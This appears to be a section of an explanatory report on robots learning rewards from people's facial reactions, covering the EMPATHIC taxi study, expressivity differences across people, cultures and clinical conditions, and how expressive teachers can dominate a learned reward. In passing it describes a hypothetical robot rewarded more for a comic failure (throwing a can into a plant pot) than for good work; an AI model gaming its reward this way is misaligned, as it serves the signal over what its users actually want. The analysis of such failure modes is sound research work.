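Cui and colleagues did not use key presses in their EMPATHIC experiment. The 17 participants, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned $6 for each passenger, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Each participant started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease the taxi for each of three sessions, and exchanged their remaining chips for a gift card at the end. They had also practised driving the taxi, so they understood what they were watching.

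The payments let the researchers label each reaction without asking anyone for an opinion. Picking up a passenger was worth $6 to the person watching, who presumably approved. The label is still a substitute for the person's own evaluation, which nobody recorded.

The researchers made the taxi head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars at random, and sometimes switch targets on the way, because they hoped surprises would produce more reactions.

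Before building any software, the six researchers checked whether they themselves could read the reactions. Each watched a recording of every participant alongside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed ranking scores −1, and guessing averages 0.

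The researchers' mean score was .209, equivalent to putting about 60% of pairs in the right order. The best researcher scored .569, or about 78% of pairs, and was the only one who clearly beat chance. The worst scored below zero. The participants' reactions therefore contained useful information, but most of the people who had designed the experiment couldn't reliably find it.

### Smiles, nods and frowns

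Two of the researchers then watched the recordings without seeing the game and marked every smile, pout, raised eyebrow, frown, nod, head shake and eye-roll. Smiles made up a large share of these gestures, but they were not strongly related to good or bad events. Nods were associated with good events and frowns with bad ones, typically about a second and a half after the event.

A robot using a table that gives every smile +1 would have learned little from these teachers' smiles, one of their most common reactions, and would have ignored their nods. Cui and colleagues note that the finding may be specific to their experiment, and a taxi that drives straight into a parked car may amuse people more than most robots do. But the finding is consistent with the studies in which people smiled at a broken web form or a faulty robot.

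Nods may have been more useful because people use them to mean "yes". The participants watched in an isolated room, so their nodding is a little surprising, although Fridlund would say they could have been treating the taxi as an audience.

The reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 looked similar. A robot could perhaps learn from them that it had made a mistake, but not how serious the mistake was.

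### From a reaction to a ranking

The researchers' software turned these reactions into an estimate of reward in five steps:

1. OpenFace 2.0 codes the action units and the position of the head in each video image.
2. A frequency analysis of the last 50 sets of head measurements picks out rhythmic movements, such as nods and head shakes.
3. The program merges neighbouring images, keeping the highest value of each measurement so that a brief movement isn't lost. It then collects the measurements from the event and the next few seconds.
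4. A small neural network estimates the probability that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5.
5. The agent uses Bayes' rule to combine these estimates and work out which kind of object has which value.

The network is the reaction mapping. The researchers also trained it to predict which gestures they had marked, which improved its results. It received no information about the taxi or the map, so they could try it on a different task.

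An example with numbers shows how the last step works. There are six ways to assign three values to three kinds of object, and the agent first treats them as equally likely. The probability that passengers are worth +6 is therefore one in three. Suppose a passenger gets in, and the network gives a probability of .5 to +6, .3 to −1 and .2 to −5 based on the teacher's reaction. The probability that passengers are worth +6 rises to 50%. The taxi then hits a parked car, and the network gives .2 to +6 and .4 to each of the negative values. This makes parked cars less likely to be worth +6, so the probability for passengers rises again, to about 57%.

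Each reaction moves the estimate only a little, which is sensible when the cues are weak. But the agent treats the reactions as independent, so a teacher's good mood could make it overconfident.

### How well the mapping worked

Cui and colleagues first tested the mapping on a held-out session from each participant. It ranked the objects significantly better than guessing. However, it was trained on other sessions from the same people, so this test doesn't show how well it would work on new people.

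They then let the taxi learn live from ten new people. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the participants were the researchers' friends, who watched at home without pay or practice. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than it would have by driving at random. In seven, the ranking that the agent rated most likely at the end was one that led to the best driving. Two of the six possible rankings do so, the two that put passengers first, so guessing would pick one of them in seven or more sessions only about 2% of the time. The agent became confident in only three sessions that passengers were the most valuable.

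This small test is the best evidence in these experiments that an agent can learn from strangers' faces without asking them to teach. But the problem was easy, because the agent only had to choose among six rankings and already knew which objects mattered.

For the last test, 14 of the original participants watched the robot arm sort rubbish. The mapping scored how positive their reactions looked during each of eight attempts, and the researchers averaged the scores across viewers. Ranking the attempts by average score agreed well with ranking them by the reward they had earned (tau = .70). The averages ranged only from .045 to .163, and each came from about 12 viewers. A robot with a single teacher could not average out that person's quirks in the same way.

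The researchers also tried to predict from facial reactions whether each of the taxi's moves was the best one available, and how surprising it was, but these models did no better than always predicting the average. One likely reason is that a face changes little between one move and the next, even when the first is right and the second wrong. This kind of mapping is therefore more useful for judging a distinct event, such as a can landing in the bin, than for judging the many small arm movements that led up to it.

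The 2025 and 2026 face studies in the previous section, including the ERR@HRI competitions, detect errors but do not use the results to train a robot. Some recent work uses brain signals instead of faces. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), for example, uses the brain response that appears when a person notices a robot's error.

### What a learned mapping fixes

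With fixed values for each expression, the sorting robot earned more for throwing a can into the plant pot than for good work. Suppose the designer instead trains it to estimate, from a facial expression, the probability that its action was good work. In the training recordings, half of the robot's actions are good work, a quarter are dull errors and a quarter are comic failures. With the same invented rates of smiling and frowning as before, good work accounts for 43% of the smiles, 20% of the frowns and 62% of the blank faces. If the robot is rewarded with these probabilities, it gets more for a blank face than for a smile.

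The table gives the average reward for each behaviour. The last column assumes that the recordings contained equal amounts of good work and dull errors, but no comic failures.

| Behaviour | Fixed values | Mapping trained with comic failures | Mapping trained without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | .25 | .54 | .54 |
| Dull error | −.05 | .48 | .46 |
| Comic failure | .45 | .44 | .52 |

The scales differ, so only the order within each column matters. When the recordings include comic failures, the mapping ranks all three behaviours sensibly. Without them, it still treats a smile as a good sign and scores the comic failure almost as high as good work. The robot would then need many attempts to tell the two apart, and if it had to risk one kind of mistake, it would choose to throw the can.

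A designer therefore has to anticipate the kinds of mistake the robot will make and collect people's reactions to them in advance. That is difficult when the robot is still learning, because it makes new mistakes as its behaviour changes. Reactions to one task can even cause software to make errors on another, as happened with the cooking and ranking recordings.

The mapping's input also doesn't include what the robot has just done. Cui and colleagues left this out so that the mapping could work on new tasks, but as a result it can't distinguish a laugh at a flying can from a laugh at a successful catch if the facial expressions are the same. A designer could add the robot's actions to the input, but would then have to collect new recordings for each task.

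Learning the values of expressions doesn't help with reactions that have nothing to do with the robot, either. The people teaching the taxi had money at stake and little else to look at. Cui and colleagues point out that people at home are often busy with their own tasks, so a robot would first have to identify which reactions were to its behaviour.

Cui and colleagues trained their mapping on 17 people aged 18 to 28, and warn that such a mapping may work less well for people unlike those in its training data. They expect better results from training it on the individual user.

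## Differences in expressivity between people, cultures and clinical groups

How well a reaction mapping works for new people depends on how their facial reactions differ from those in its training data. Some people make the usual movements, but smaller, and others make different movements or mean something different by the same ones.

### Smaller signals and different signals

Suppose software scores how far a teacher's lip corners rise, from 0 to 5. One teacher averages 3.0 after good work and 0.5 after errors, and a second averages 0.6 and 0.1. Their scores differ only in amount, so the robot can make them match by multiplying the second teacher's by five. A third teacher presses their lips together when pleased and grins when embarrassed. Multiplying this teacher's scores won't help because the expressions differ in form and meaning, so the robot has to learn what this teacher's movements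 mean.

Rescaling doesn't fully correct for a difference in amount either. If the software makes random errors of the same size for every face, multiplying the second teacher's scores by five also multiplies the errors by five. If those errors were the only source of variation, the robot would need about 25 times as many reactions to judge the second teacher's approval as reliably as the first's. Software that reports only whether someone is smiling may miss the second teacher's smiles altogether, and rescaling can't recover them.

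### How much individuals differ

A person's expressivity is how much and how often their face moves. In *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous*, Kavanagh, Whitehouse and Waller (2024) tested whether expressivity is a stable trait. In their first study, 52 people each had a video call with a woman posing as another participant. She chatted with them, argued for 80% of a shared bonus and told a joke that made no sense. Software coded 16 action units, and the researchers combined six measures, such as the number of movements per minute and their variety, into one score.

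People who were expressive in one part of the call tended to be expressive in the others. Their scores correlated at .82 between the two friendly conversations, and at about .60 between either of those and the argument over money. The second study used recordings of 1,315 Americans chatting with strangers. How much people moved their faces in one conversation correlated at .74 with how much they did in their others. For conversations at least four months apart, the correlation was .55. The variety of their movements was less stable, with corresponding correlations of .59 and .36.

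If expressivity follows a bell curve, someone who moves their face more than average in one conversation has about a 77% chance of doing so in their other conversations, and a 69% chance four months later. A robot could therefore measure a teacher's usual expressivity in one session and use that measurement in the next, but it should repeat the measurement occasionally.

People differed widely. The Americans smiled with raised cheeks 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 24 percentage points. Someone one standard deviation above the average smiled 64% of the time, and someone one standard deviation below it smiled 16% of the time. A teacher who watches a robot in silence will probably smile less than both of them.

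The people who smiled most may have enjoyed the conversation most, so these figures don't show that people's faces differ when their feelings are the same. But enjoyment probably doesn't explain all of the difference, and some people's faces may move more readily than others'. In the first study, the woman leaned into the camera and smiled for 15 seconds while the participants tried to keep a straight face, and the more expressive people found this harder.

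Anatomy could be one reason people differ in expressivity. Sato, Hyniewska and colleagues (2019), in *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, cite research showing that some people lack the muscle that pulls the brows together. Such a person may disapprove of the robot as much as anyone without producing the frown it uses to detect disapproval. However, *Linking individual variation in facial musculature to facial behavior in rhesus macaques* points out that researchers know little about how far differences in people's muscles explain differences in their expressions.

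### Sex and age

Women smile more than men on average, but the difference is small. *A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions* (McDuff, Kodra and colleagues, 2017) analysed webcam recordings of 1,862 people in five countries watching ten advertisements each at home. Women smiled in 26.0% of the recordings and men in 19.7%. Men lowered their brows slightly more often, in 22.0% of recordings compared with 19.3% for women. Men and women in each country saw the same advertisements, but may not have enjoyed them equally.

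A robot could infer very little about how likely its teacher is to smile from the teacher's sex. If a randomly chosen woman and man each watched one advertisement and reacted independently, both or neither would smile about 65% of the time. Only the woman would smile 21% of the time, and only the man 15%. Sex accounts for less than 1% of the variation in whether a recording contains a smile.

Children get steadily better at producing facial expressions between the ages of 5 and 13, but even 13-year-olds can't yet produce all of them perfectly, according to *Children with autism spectrum disorder produce more ambiguous and less socially meaningful facial expressions*. This research covers expressions children make on purpose, so their spontaneous smiles may be closer to an adult's.

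### Display rules

In 1940, the psychologist Otto Klineberg suggested that culture could influence expressions by affecting what people feel in a situation, whether they show the feeling, and what an expression means (summarised by Girard and McDuff in *Historical heterogeneity predicts smiling*). Display rules concern whether people show what they feel.

Much of the evidence about display rules comes from asking people what they think they should do. *Mapping expressive differences around the world* reports a survey of more than 5,000 people in 32 countries. Respondents generally thought people should show more emotion to members of their own group than to outsiders. People in individualist countries, where independence matters more than group ties, were more in favour of showing emotions, especially positive ones.

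Rychlowska, Miyamoto and colleagues (2015), in *Heterogeneity of long-history migration explains cultural differences in reports of emotional expressivity*, argue that where people from many places settled together, they could not rely on a shared language or customs, so it helped to show feelings clearly. They counted how many of today's countries were home to each population's ancestors in 1500. Populations with more source countries tended to approve more of showing emotion, with a correlation of .50 across countries.

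The effect on an individual's answers was much smaller. Each additional source country raised a person's approval score by about .001 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. The United States has 83 source countries and Japan has one, so by this estimate their average scores would differ by only about .08.

### Smiling across countries

People's facial expressions may not match their beliefs about how they should behave. A 2017 study by Girard, McDuff and Rana el Kaliouby used software to analyse the faces of 740,984 people in 12 countries as they watched television advertisements. People from more individualist countries lowered their brows more. They also smiled more when watching in a market research facility, but among those watching at home, people from less individualist countries smiled more. A designer who ranked countries by how much people smiled in a laboratory might therefore get the order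 wrong for household robots.

In their next study, Girard and McDuff analysed 866,726 people in market research facilities in 31 countries. Each person watched up to ten advertisements, and the researchers used the one during which that person smiled for the largest share of the time. These are the averages for some of the countries:

| Country | Share of the advertisement spent smiling | Source countries since 1500 |
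|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.5% | 83 |
| Egypt | 10.9% | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 9.3% | 25 |
| Brazil | 7.8% | 25 |
| Russia | 6.5% | 5 |
| China | 3.4% | 1 |
| Japan | 2.8% | 1 |
| India | 2.4% | 3 |
| Indonesia | 1.7% | 2 |

People tended to smile more in countries whose populations came from more source countries. The correlation was .56 with the number of source countries on a logarithmic scale, which would account for about 31% of the variation between national averages. Egypt is a clear exception, since it has only two source countries but its people smiled more than those of any other country except the United States.

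The link between population density and expressivity is less certain. People in densely populated countries smiled less in this study, but an earlier study of 84 Olympic athletes from 35 countries found that those from densely populated countries were more expressive.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence that equally pleased people smile different amounts. First, each country had its own advertisements, and the American ones may have been funnier. Second, people in some countries may enjoy themselves more than people in others. *Heterogeneity of long-history migration predicts smiling, laughter and positive emotion* (Niedenthal, Rychlowska and colleagues, 2018) used surveys from 142 countries that asked people whether they had smiled or laughed a lot the day before. The answers correlated at .32 with the number of source countries, but reports of having enjoyed the day correlated at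 .38, so people in countries with more source countries may smile more partly because they enjoy themselves more.

A better comparison would show everyone the same thing and ask how they felt. According to Hume AI, the company where Cowen works, people from different cultures in the webcam study by Cowen and colleagues reported similar feelings about the same videos but differed in the intensity of their expressions. The difference between cultures here seems to be in how much people express.

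Even large differences between national averages are little help in predicting how expressive one teacher will be. The 31 averages had a mean of 6.2% and a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, or about 41% of the mean. Among the Americans whom Kavanagh and colleagues studied, the standard deviation was about 59% of the mean. Although the settings were very different, this suggests that people in one country can vary at least as much, relative to their average, as countries do.

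### The same smile with another meaning

Cultures may also differ in what a smile means. Rychlowska and colleagues asked 726 people in nine countries to rate 15 possible reasons why people in their culture smile. The answers fell into two broad patterns, one giving more weight to friendly reasons, such as wanting to be someone's close friend, and the other to status, such as feeling superior to someone. The first pattern was more common in countries whose populations descend from migrants from many places. Nine countries is a small sample, and the researchers measured beliefs about smiles rather than smiles. But if the beliefs are accurate, a robot cannot correct for the difference by counting each smile as a larger or smaller reward.

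The form of a smile can also vary between cultures. *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* cites evidence that Canadians typically raise their cheeks when they pose a smile and people in Gabon do not. Software that ignored smiles without raised cheeks would therefore discard many posed smiles from Gabon.

### Six imagined situations in Japan

Sato and colleagues tested whether people make the faces that basic emotion theory predicts. They asked 65 Japanese participants to show how they would normally look in six situations. For happiness, they imagined receiving a present they had wanted for a long time, and for surprise, they imagined a kitten jumping out of a box they had expected to be empty. The other situations were smelly kitchen rubbish, a power cut when alone at night, a best friend moving away and someone doing something the participant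 strongly disliked. Participants could practise while watching their own face on a screen.

FaceReader, the commercial program used in the study of dog pictures, scored each face for six emotions and neutrality. The intended emotion clearly scored highest only for happiness and surprise. When the participants copied photographs of the standard faces, each of the six intended emotions scored highest, so they were able to make the other expressions.

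The four unclear expressions failed in different ways. The angry and sad faces scored higher for the intended emotion than for any other emotion, but not detectably higher than for neutrality. They may have been weak versions of the predicted faces. Rescaling for intensity would not fix the disgusted faces, which scored about as high for anger and sadness as for disgust, or the frightened faces, which scored detectably higher for fear than for happiness but not than for anything else.

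The results may not be specific to Japan, because Sato and colleagues tested nobody from another country. They also describe similar studies in Canada, Italy and Germany that gave the theory only partial support. The clear result for happiness is encouraging for robot designers, though the participants made their expressions on purpose and had rehearsed them.

### Autism and alexithymia

Autistic people make fewer and shorter spontaneous facial expressions on average than non-autistic people, according to a meta-analysis led by Dominic Trevisan and summarised in *New Technologies as Promising Tools for Assessing Facial Emotion Expressions Impairments*. The meta-analysis also found their expressions to be less accurate and lower in quality.

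Individual studies are less consistent. Trevisan, Bowering and Birmingham (2016), in *Alexithymia, but not autism spectrum disorder, may be related to the production*, showed emotional videos to 17 autistic and 17 non-autistic children while software coded their facial expressions. The only detectable difference between the groups was in how neutral they looked. If the scores follow bell curves, the published effect size implies that the two groups overlapped by about two-thirds.

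Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions, did predict how much the children's faces moved. It is common among autistic people, but non-autistic people can have it too. Once Trevisan and colleagues took alexithymia into account, autistic traits had no detectable relation to the amount of expression.

In *Mismatching Expressions*, Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues (2026) measured the form of expressions in more detail. They asked 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults to imagine feeling angry, happy and sad as strongly as they could, and to show each emotion 16 times in silence and 16 times while speaking. A phone's depth camera tracked 44 facial movements. The researchers transferred the movements to a standard computer-generated face before measuring how jerky they were, so that differences in face shape would not affect that measure.

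When showing anger, autistic participants lowered their brows less and used their mouths more than non-autistic participants did. Their silent happy expressions had a weaker smile and less movement around the eyes and cheeks. At the peak of the silent expressions, the groups differed on 20 of the 44 movements for happiness, but on only two for anger and one for sadness. When people showed happiness while speaking, the groups differed on only five movements on average, and raising the lip corners was not one of them.

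A robot could partly correct for a weaker smile by rescaling, but not for anger that appears in the mouth instead of the brows. Alexithymia produced a difference that is even harder to handle. When speaking, people with more alexithymia smiled more while showing anger and turned the corners of their mouths down more while showing happiness. This made their angry and happy faces harder to tell apart, whether or not they were autistic.

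The robot could not tell from an autism diagnosis which teachers have this pattern. On an alexithymia questionnaire scored from 20 to 100, the autistic participants averaged 62 and the non-autistic participants averaged 43. Given the published spread of scores, a randomly chosen non-autistic participant would score higher than a randomly chosen autistic one about 15% of the time.

All of these expressions were deliberate. Keating and colleagues cite evidence that autistic people's happy expressions are harder to recognise than other people's when posed, but not when spontaneous. The difference may therefore be smaller in a teacher who is watching a robot without posing.

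### Schizophrenia and depression

People with schizophrenia often show less positive expression. *Moderation Effect of Emotional Expressivity on the Associations Between Schizotypal Traits* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which patients made fewer positive expressions than other people during pleasant films, but more negative ones during unpleasant films. In another study, patients smiled less while recalling both good and bad events. Rescaling every facial movement by the same amount would not correct for both fewer smiles and more negative expressions.

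People with schizophrenia tend to get less pleasure from being with others, which may explain at least part of the difference in their expressivity. Part of the difference may also lie in the form of their expressions. *Dimensional Information-Theoretic Measurement of Facial Emotion Expressions in Schizophrenia* presents a program that measures this by scoring how ambiguous and how distinctive a person's expressions are.

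Girard and McDuff note that people who are currently depressed smile less than people who have recovered. Loss of pleasure is a central symptom of depression, so a depressed teacher's face may accurately show how they feel. It could still mislead the robot, because someone who takes no pleasure in seeing the can put in the bin may be quite sure that it belongs there. The mismatch in this case is between the teacher's evaluation and their feeling, and it arises before any facial expression.

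### Parkinson's disease and facial palsy

Parkinson's disease and facial palsy mainly affect how the face moves. Parkinson's disease makes many movements slower and smaller, including those of the face, so a teacher who has it may be delighted with the robot and barely smile. Because this is mostly a difference in amount, rescaling should help as long as the camera can detect the movement. The disease usually gets worse over time, so the robot would have to keep updating the scale. Some people with Parkinson's also become depressed, in which case a still face could reflect their feelings as well as their difficulty moving.

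Facial palsy is weakness or paralysis of the facial muscles, often on one side and usually caused by damage to the facial nerve. If one side still works normally, the robot could measure that side alone, because averaging the two sides would score a full smile as half a smile. A one-sided smile also differs in form, not just in amount. The American students who sorted computer-animated smiles associated uneven ones with superiority, so a stranger might think a pleased teacher with facial palsy was sneering.

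### How observers judge unexpressive people

Kavanagh and colleagues tested how well observers understood people who differed in expressivity. They showed 176 raters silent clips from the video calls, asked questions such as whether the person had found the joke funny, and compared the answers with what the callers themselves had said. Raters liked the more expressive callers more and thought they could read them better, but their answers about these callers were no more accurate.

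The raters therefore seem to have been wrong to think that unexpressive people were harder to read. Only 47 callers had complete enough data for this comparison, so it could have missed a small difference. None of the callers reported a medical condition that affected their face, and raters might do worse with someone who has Parkinson's disease or facial palsy.

In studies that Keating and colleagues review, non-autistic observers also tend to find autistic people's expressions odd, awkward or mechanical. The studies have conflicting results on whether the expressions look more or less intense than other people's. Keating and colleagues suggest that autistic people's smiles may seem less natural to observers because the eyes and cheeks move less, but they stress that the happiness behind such a smile may be real.

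The observers were more confident about expressive people but no more accurate, so a designer who trains a robot on observers' labels might not improve it by giving more weight to the confident ones.

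## How expressive teachers gain more influence over the learned reward

A household robot may have several teachers. If it adds up their reactions, a teacher whose face moves a lot will affect the learned reward more than one whose face moves little, even when both feel equally strongly. This can happen without the designer deciding to favour anyone.

### Four flatmates and a singing robot

Suppose four flatmates share the sorting robot, and it starts to sing while it works. One likes the singing and three dislike it, all equally strongly, but the one who likes it has a very expressive face. On a scale from −1 to +1, software scores that person's reaction at +.8 and each of the others' at −.2. The total is .8 − .6 = +.2, so the robot keeps singing even though three of its four teachers want it to stop.

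More data makes this worse. If each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the total favours the singing about 69% of the time after one reaction from each flatmate, and about 99% of the time after 25 reactions from each.

To count only clear expressions, the designer might ignore any reading weaker than .3 and score the rest as +1 or −1. The software would then register the expressive flatmate's smile 99% of the time, but each other flatmate's frown only 31% of the time. The average reward for singing would still be slightly positive, about +.09.

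A reaction mapping can favour expressive people before the robot starts learning from its teachers. Training adjusts the mapping to reduce its total error on the recordings. A face that barely moves looks much the same after good and bad events, so the mapping's prediction for it stays close to the average, and most of what the mapping learns comes from people who react visibly. If those people frown when displeased, the mapping will learn to recognise frowns, but it may give a neutral score to a reserved teacher who presses their lips together instead.

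The photographs used to train expression software probably contain too many strong expressions as well. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined samples from two large collections of web images and judged 41% of the pictures to be posed. Some showed film actors, and others showed models against a plain background. The figure is rough, partly because the researchers also counted smiles without raised cheeks as posed.

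Tests can leave out weak expressions too. *Bridging the gap in FER* (Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues, 2025) compared software's accuracy across age groups using laboratory photographs, chosen partly to avoid low-intensity expressions. This made the labels more reliable, but the test can't measure how well the software reads reserved people.

### Faces that software misreads

Expression software also makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others, and one of the largest gaps involves facial palsy. In *Facing Asymmetry* (Büchner, Penzel and colleagues, 2024), 36 people with one-sided palsy and 36 healthy people imitated expressions, and the researchers focused on the happy ones. Programs trained on one standard dataset were right 97.40% of the time for the healthy people and 58.25% for the patients. If the programs mistook every missed smile for a neutral face, a patient's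 smiles would affect a robot's reward about 60% as much as a healthy person's. The figure would be about 17% if they mistook them all for negative expressions.

The researchers filmed the two groups with different cameras, which may explain part of the gap, so they also generated 200 artificial faces and reduced the movement on one side of each. All 17 programs they tested responded more weakly to the less symmetrical expressions. However, reducing movement on one side also reduces the face's total movement, which may matter as much as the symmetry. Müller, Zeier and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients*, injected 11 patients with botulinum toxin, which relaxes overactive muscles. The patients' faces became more symmetrical, but FaceReader's emotion scores did not detectably improve. The researchers suggest this was because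 the treated muscles moved less, though 11 patients are too few to be sure.

Expression recognition can also be less accurate for older people. The most accurate of Gaya-Morey and colleagues' standard networks had an F1 score of .84 for adults under 60 and .75 for people over 60. It often mistook older people's neutral faces for angry or sad ones, perhaps because of wrinkles. All the photographs of over-60s came from a single collection, so the gap may not be entirely due to age.

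An older teacher who calmly watches the robot might therefore give it a negative reward whatever it does. This would do little harm if the teacher watched all of its work, but if the teacher is only in the kitchen, the robot could learn to avoid working there.

The evidence of a gap is less clear for children. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, tested five programs, including OpenFace 3.0, on photographs of children. The programs were right 66% to 96% of the time on posed studio portraits and 49% to 64% on a more varied collection. They were right 44% to 68% of the time on a standard set of mostly adult web photographs, so the children's faces were not obviously harder to read.

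An open mouth made a clearer difference. On the varied collection, the programs were right about 46% of the children with open mouths and 69% of those with closed mouths, partly because they tended to label a dropped jaw as surprise. After the researchers adjusted for the different emotions in the two sets, a gap of 10 to 21 percentage points remained. Children who talk or laugh while watching a robot may therefore be especially hard for it to read.

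The results on race and skin tone are mixed. Hallmen and colleagues found nearly the same accuracy for White children (61%) and Black children (60%). Accuracy was lower for South Asian children (53%), but the study included only ten of them.

Khan and Stinson ran two programs on photographs of adults and children. Among the faces that the programs labeled with a negative emotion, 23.4% of the White people were smiling, compared with 33% of the Black people, 35.6% of the East Asian people and 37.7% of the Southeast Asian people. The differences for Latino and Middle Eastern people were not statistically significant. These percentages also depend on how often each group was smiling in the photographs, so they are not the chance that a program misreads a smile. Mistaking a smile for a negative emotion is especially harmful to a teacher because it reverses their feedback instead of just weakening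 it.

Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025), in *TrustSkin*, measured differences of up to .08 in F1 between skin-tone groups. But only 52 of their 2,864 test images showed people with dark skin. That averages six or seven images for each of the eight emotions, so a single mistake could change the accuracy for one emotion by about 15 percentage points. A shortage of images is also a problem in training, because software has little chance to learn from faces that rarely appear. In Khan and Stinson's samples of training images, only 4% showed the darkest skin tones.

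Some groups show almost no gap in detection accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) reports that OpenFace was right about raised lip corners in 88.7% of images of men and 88.5% of images of women. *Towards Fair Affective Robotics* (2021) reports that a basic action-unit detector had fairness scores of .96 for gender and .86 for race, where a higher score means more equal performance between groups. A designer therefore has to test each group separately, using the facial movements the robot will rely on.

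### One fact or four preferences

The designer of the singing robot could try to correct for expressivity by dividing each reaction by that person's usual range. The expressive flatmate's +.8 becomes +1, and the −.2 from each of the other three becomes −1. The total is now 1 − 3 = −2, and the robot stops singing.

However, rescaling also magnifies the random errors, so the standard deviation of .2 becomes .2/.8 = .25 for the expressive flatmate and .2/.2 = 1 for each of the others. When measurements differ in precision, statisticians often weight each one by its inverse variance, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. This gives the expressive flatmate a weight of 1/.25² = 16 and each of the others a weight of 1, so the singing wins again:

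| Method | Expressive flatmate | Other three together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the signals | +.8 | −.6 | +.2 |
| Divide by each person's range, then add | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Divide by range, then weight by inverse variance | +16 | −3 | +13 |

Whether this weighting makes sense depends on what the flatmates' faces are evidence of. Suppose the robot has just binned a crushed object, and the flatmates can all see whether it was a can or a paper cup. Their reactions are then all evidence about the same fact, so it is reasonable to rely most on the clearest signal. With equal weights, the robot would need about 3.6 times as many reactions to be equally precise.

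Even then, the weights of 16 and 1 account only for errors in reading the face, and the expressive flatmate could also be wrong about the object. If each person's own judgement adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 on the rescaled scale, the weights fall to about .94 and .5, and the three reserved flatmates together outweigh the expressive one. A designer also should not assume that larger movements are more informative, since Kavanagh and colleagues' raters understood expressive people no more accurately than reserved ones.

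When Cui and colleagues averaged viewers' reactions to the robot arm, they were in effect estimating a fact that was the same for every viewer. Viewers with more expressive faces may have affected the average more, but all the viewers had reason to want the same result, because their pay depended on it.

The singing is different because the flatmates have different preferences and nobody is mistaken. The expressive flatmate's smile is clear evidence of what that person wants, but it is no evidence of what the other three want. Weighting by inverse variance still lets that one person overrule them, and it would take 17 reserved flatmates to outvote the expressive one.

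Bayes' rule can have the same effect if the robot assumes that everyone wants the same thing. Suppose the clear smile multiplies the odds that the singing is good by 4, and each faint frown multiplies the odds that it is bad by 1.4. Together, the three frowns multiply the odds that it is bad by only about 2.7, so the combined evidence still favors good singing.

To avoid this, the robot can first estimate what each person wants, giving more weight to that person's clearer reactions. It can then combine the four estimates using weights that do not depend on how expressive each person is.

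### Equal weights

Giving each person equal weight is the simplest choice, but it makes the result less precise. In this example the loss of precision is small. The equally weighted total wrongly favours the singing about 13% of the time after one reaction from each person, and about 1% after four.

Giving everyone equal weight can also be unfair. If the singing gives one flatmate a headache and the others only slightly enjoy it, most people would probably want the robot to stop. Its designer could account for how strongly each person feels, but a small facial movement may mean that someone feels little or that they show little. Dividing by a person's usual range of expression can make things worse. Someone who has never seen the robot do anything they care about will have a small range, so the division makes near-indifference look like a strong opinion.

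### Personal baselines

A personal baseline consists of what the teacher's face looks like at rest and how far it usually moves. Recording the resting face would help with an older teacher whose neutral expression the software misclassifies as angry, and it could also help people with Parkinson's disease. In *Interaction- and asymmetry-aware facial blendshape analysis for objective quantification of Parkinsonian hypomimia*, Koyak, Menzel and colleagues (2026) used a phone or tablet app that fits a neutral model to each person's face. They found that people with the disease held their outer eyebrows higher at rest than healthy people did.

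Subtracting the resting face doesn't make small movements larger. To measure how much a teacher's face moves, the robot has to see them react to things they feel strongly about, which takes time and may mean annoying them on purpose. Asking them to make faces would be quicker, but people's deliberate expressions can differ from their spontaneous ones. According to Shepelenko and colleagues, an earlier study found that adjusting FaceReader to each person's neutral face only slightly improved its accuracy on deliberate expressions.

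### Models for particular people

Cui and colleagues suggest that training the mapping on the individual user may help protect groups that the training data under-represents. The user would have to supply labelled examples, perhaps by pressing a key for good or bad while the camera records their face. Reserved people would probably have to supply the most examples, because each of their reactions contains less information.

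Training on a group requires less from each person. Hallmen and colleagues found that the programs' internal measurements already contained useful information about children's expressions, but the final stage often produced the wrong result from it. Retraining only that stage on a few dozen children raised accuracy by 13 to 28 percentage points on the two largest collections of children's faces. The improvement did not extend to other collections, so a robot might need retraining for each new setting.

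Xu and colleagues had similar success with facial palsy. In *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy*, training on patients' faces raised accuracy at recognising six emotions from 23.89% to 66.58%. Accuracy was still lower for patients with severe palsy (61.67%) than for those with mild palsy (72.22%).

Designers can also give under-represented groups more weight during training. Gaya-Morey and colleagues weighted each photograph by how rare its combination of age group and expression was. The gap in F1 between younger adults and over-60s fell from .092 to .038. The younger adults' score did not fall, though the children's dropped from .78 to .77. This weighting does not help with people whose expressions are too faint to detect.

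### Exaggeration and other ways to give feedback

Teachers may also change their behaviour once they know how the robot learns, and Cui and colleagues warn that people could deliberately manipulate the robot with their reactions. If the robot adds up everyone's signals, a flatmate who hates the singing can gain influence by scowling as hard as they can. Dividing each signal by that person's range makes this harder, but someone could still keep a straight face while the robot measures their range and exaggerate afterwards.

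A teacher whose face hardly moves needs another way to give feedback, such as a button or spoken comments. A diagnosis does not reliably identify who needs one. *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease* reports that reduced facial expression affects up to 92% of people with Parkinson's disease, but clinicians rated facial expression as normal in 12 of the 34 patients studied by Koyak and colleagues. The robot could therefore offer the button to every teacher.

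Pressing a button takes effort, and people tend to do it less as training goes on. The expressive flatmate might therefore still supply hundreds of smiles for every press from someone else. To keep those smiles from outweighing the presses, the robot should combine each person's feedback into one estimate before comparing people. For something as simple as singing, it could just ask each flatmate once.

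## What an agent learns when it is rewarded for smiles

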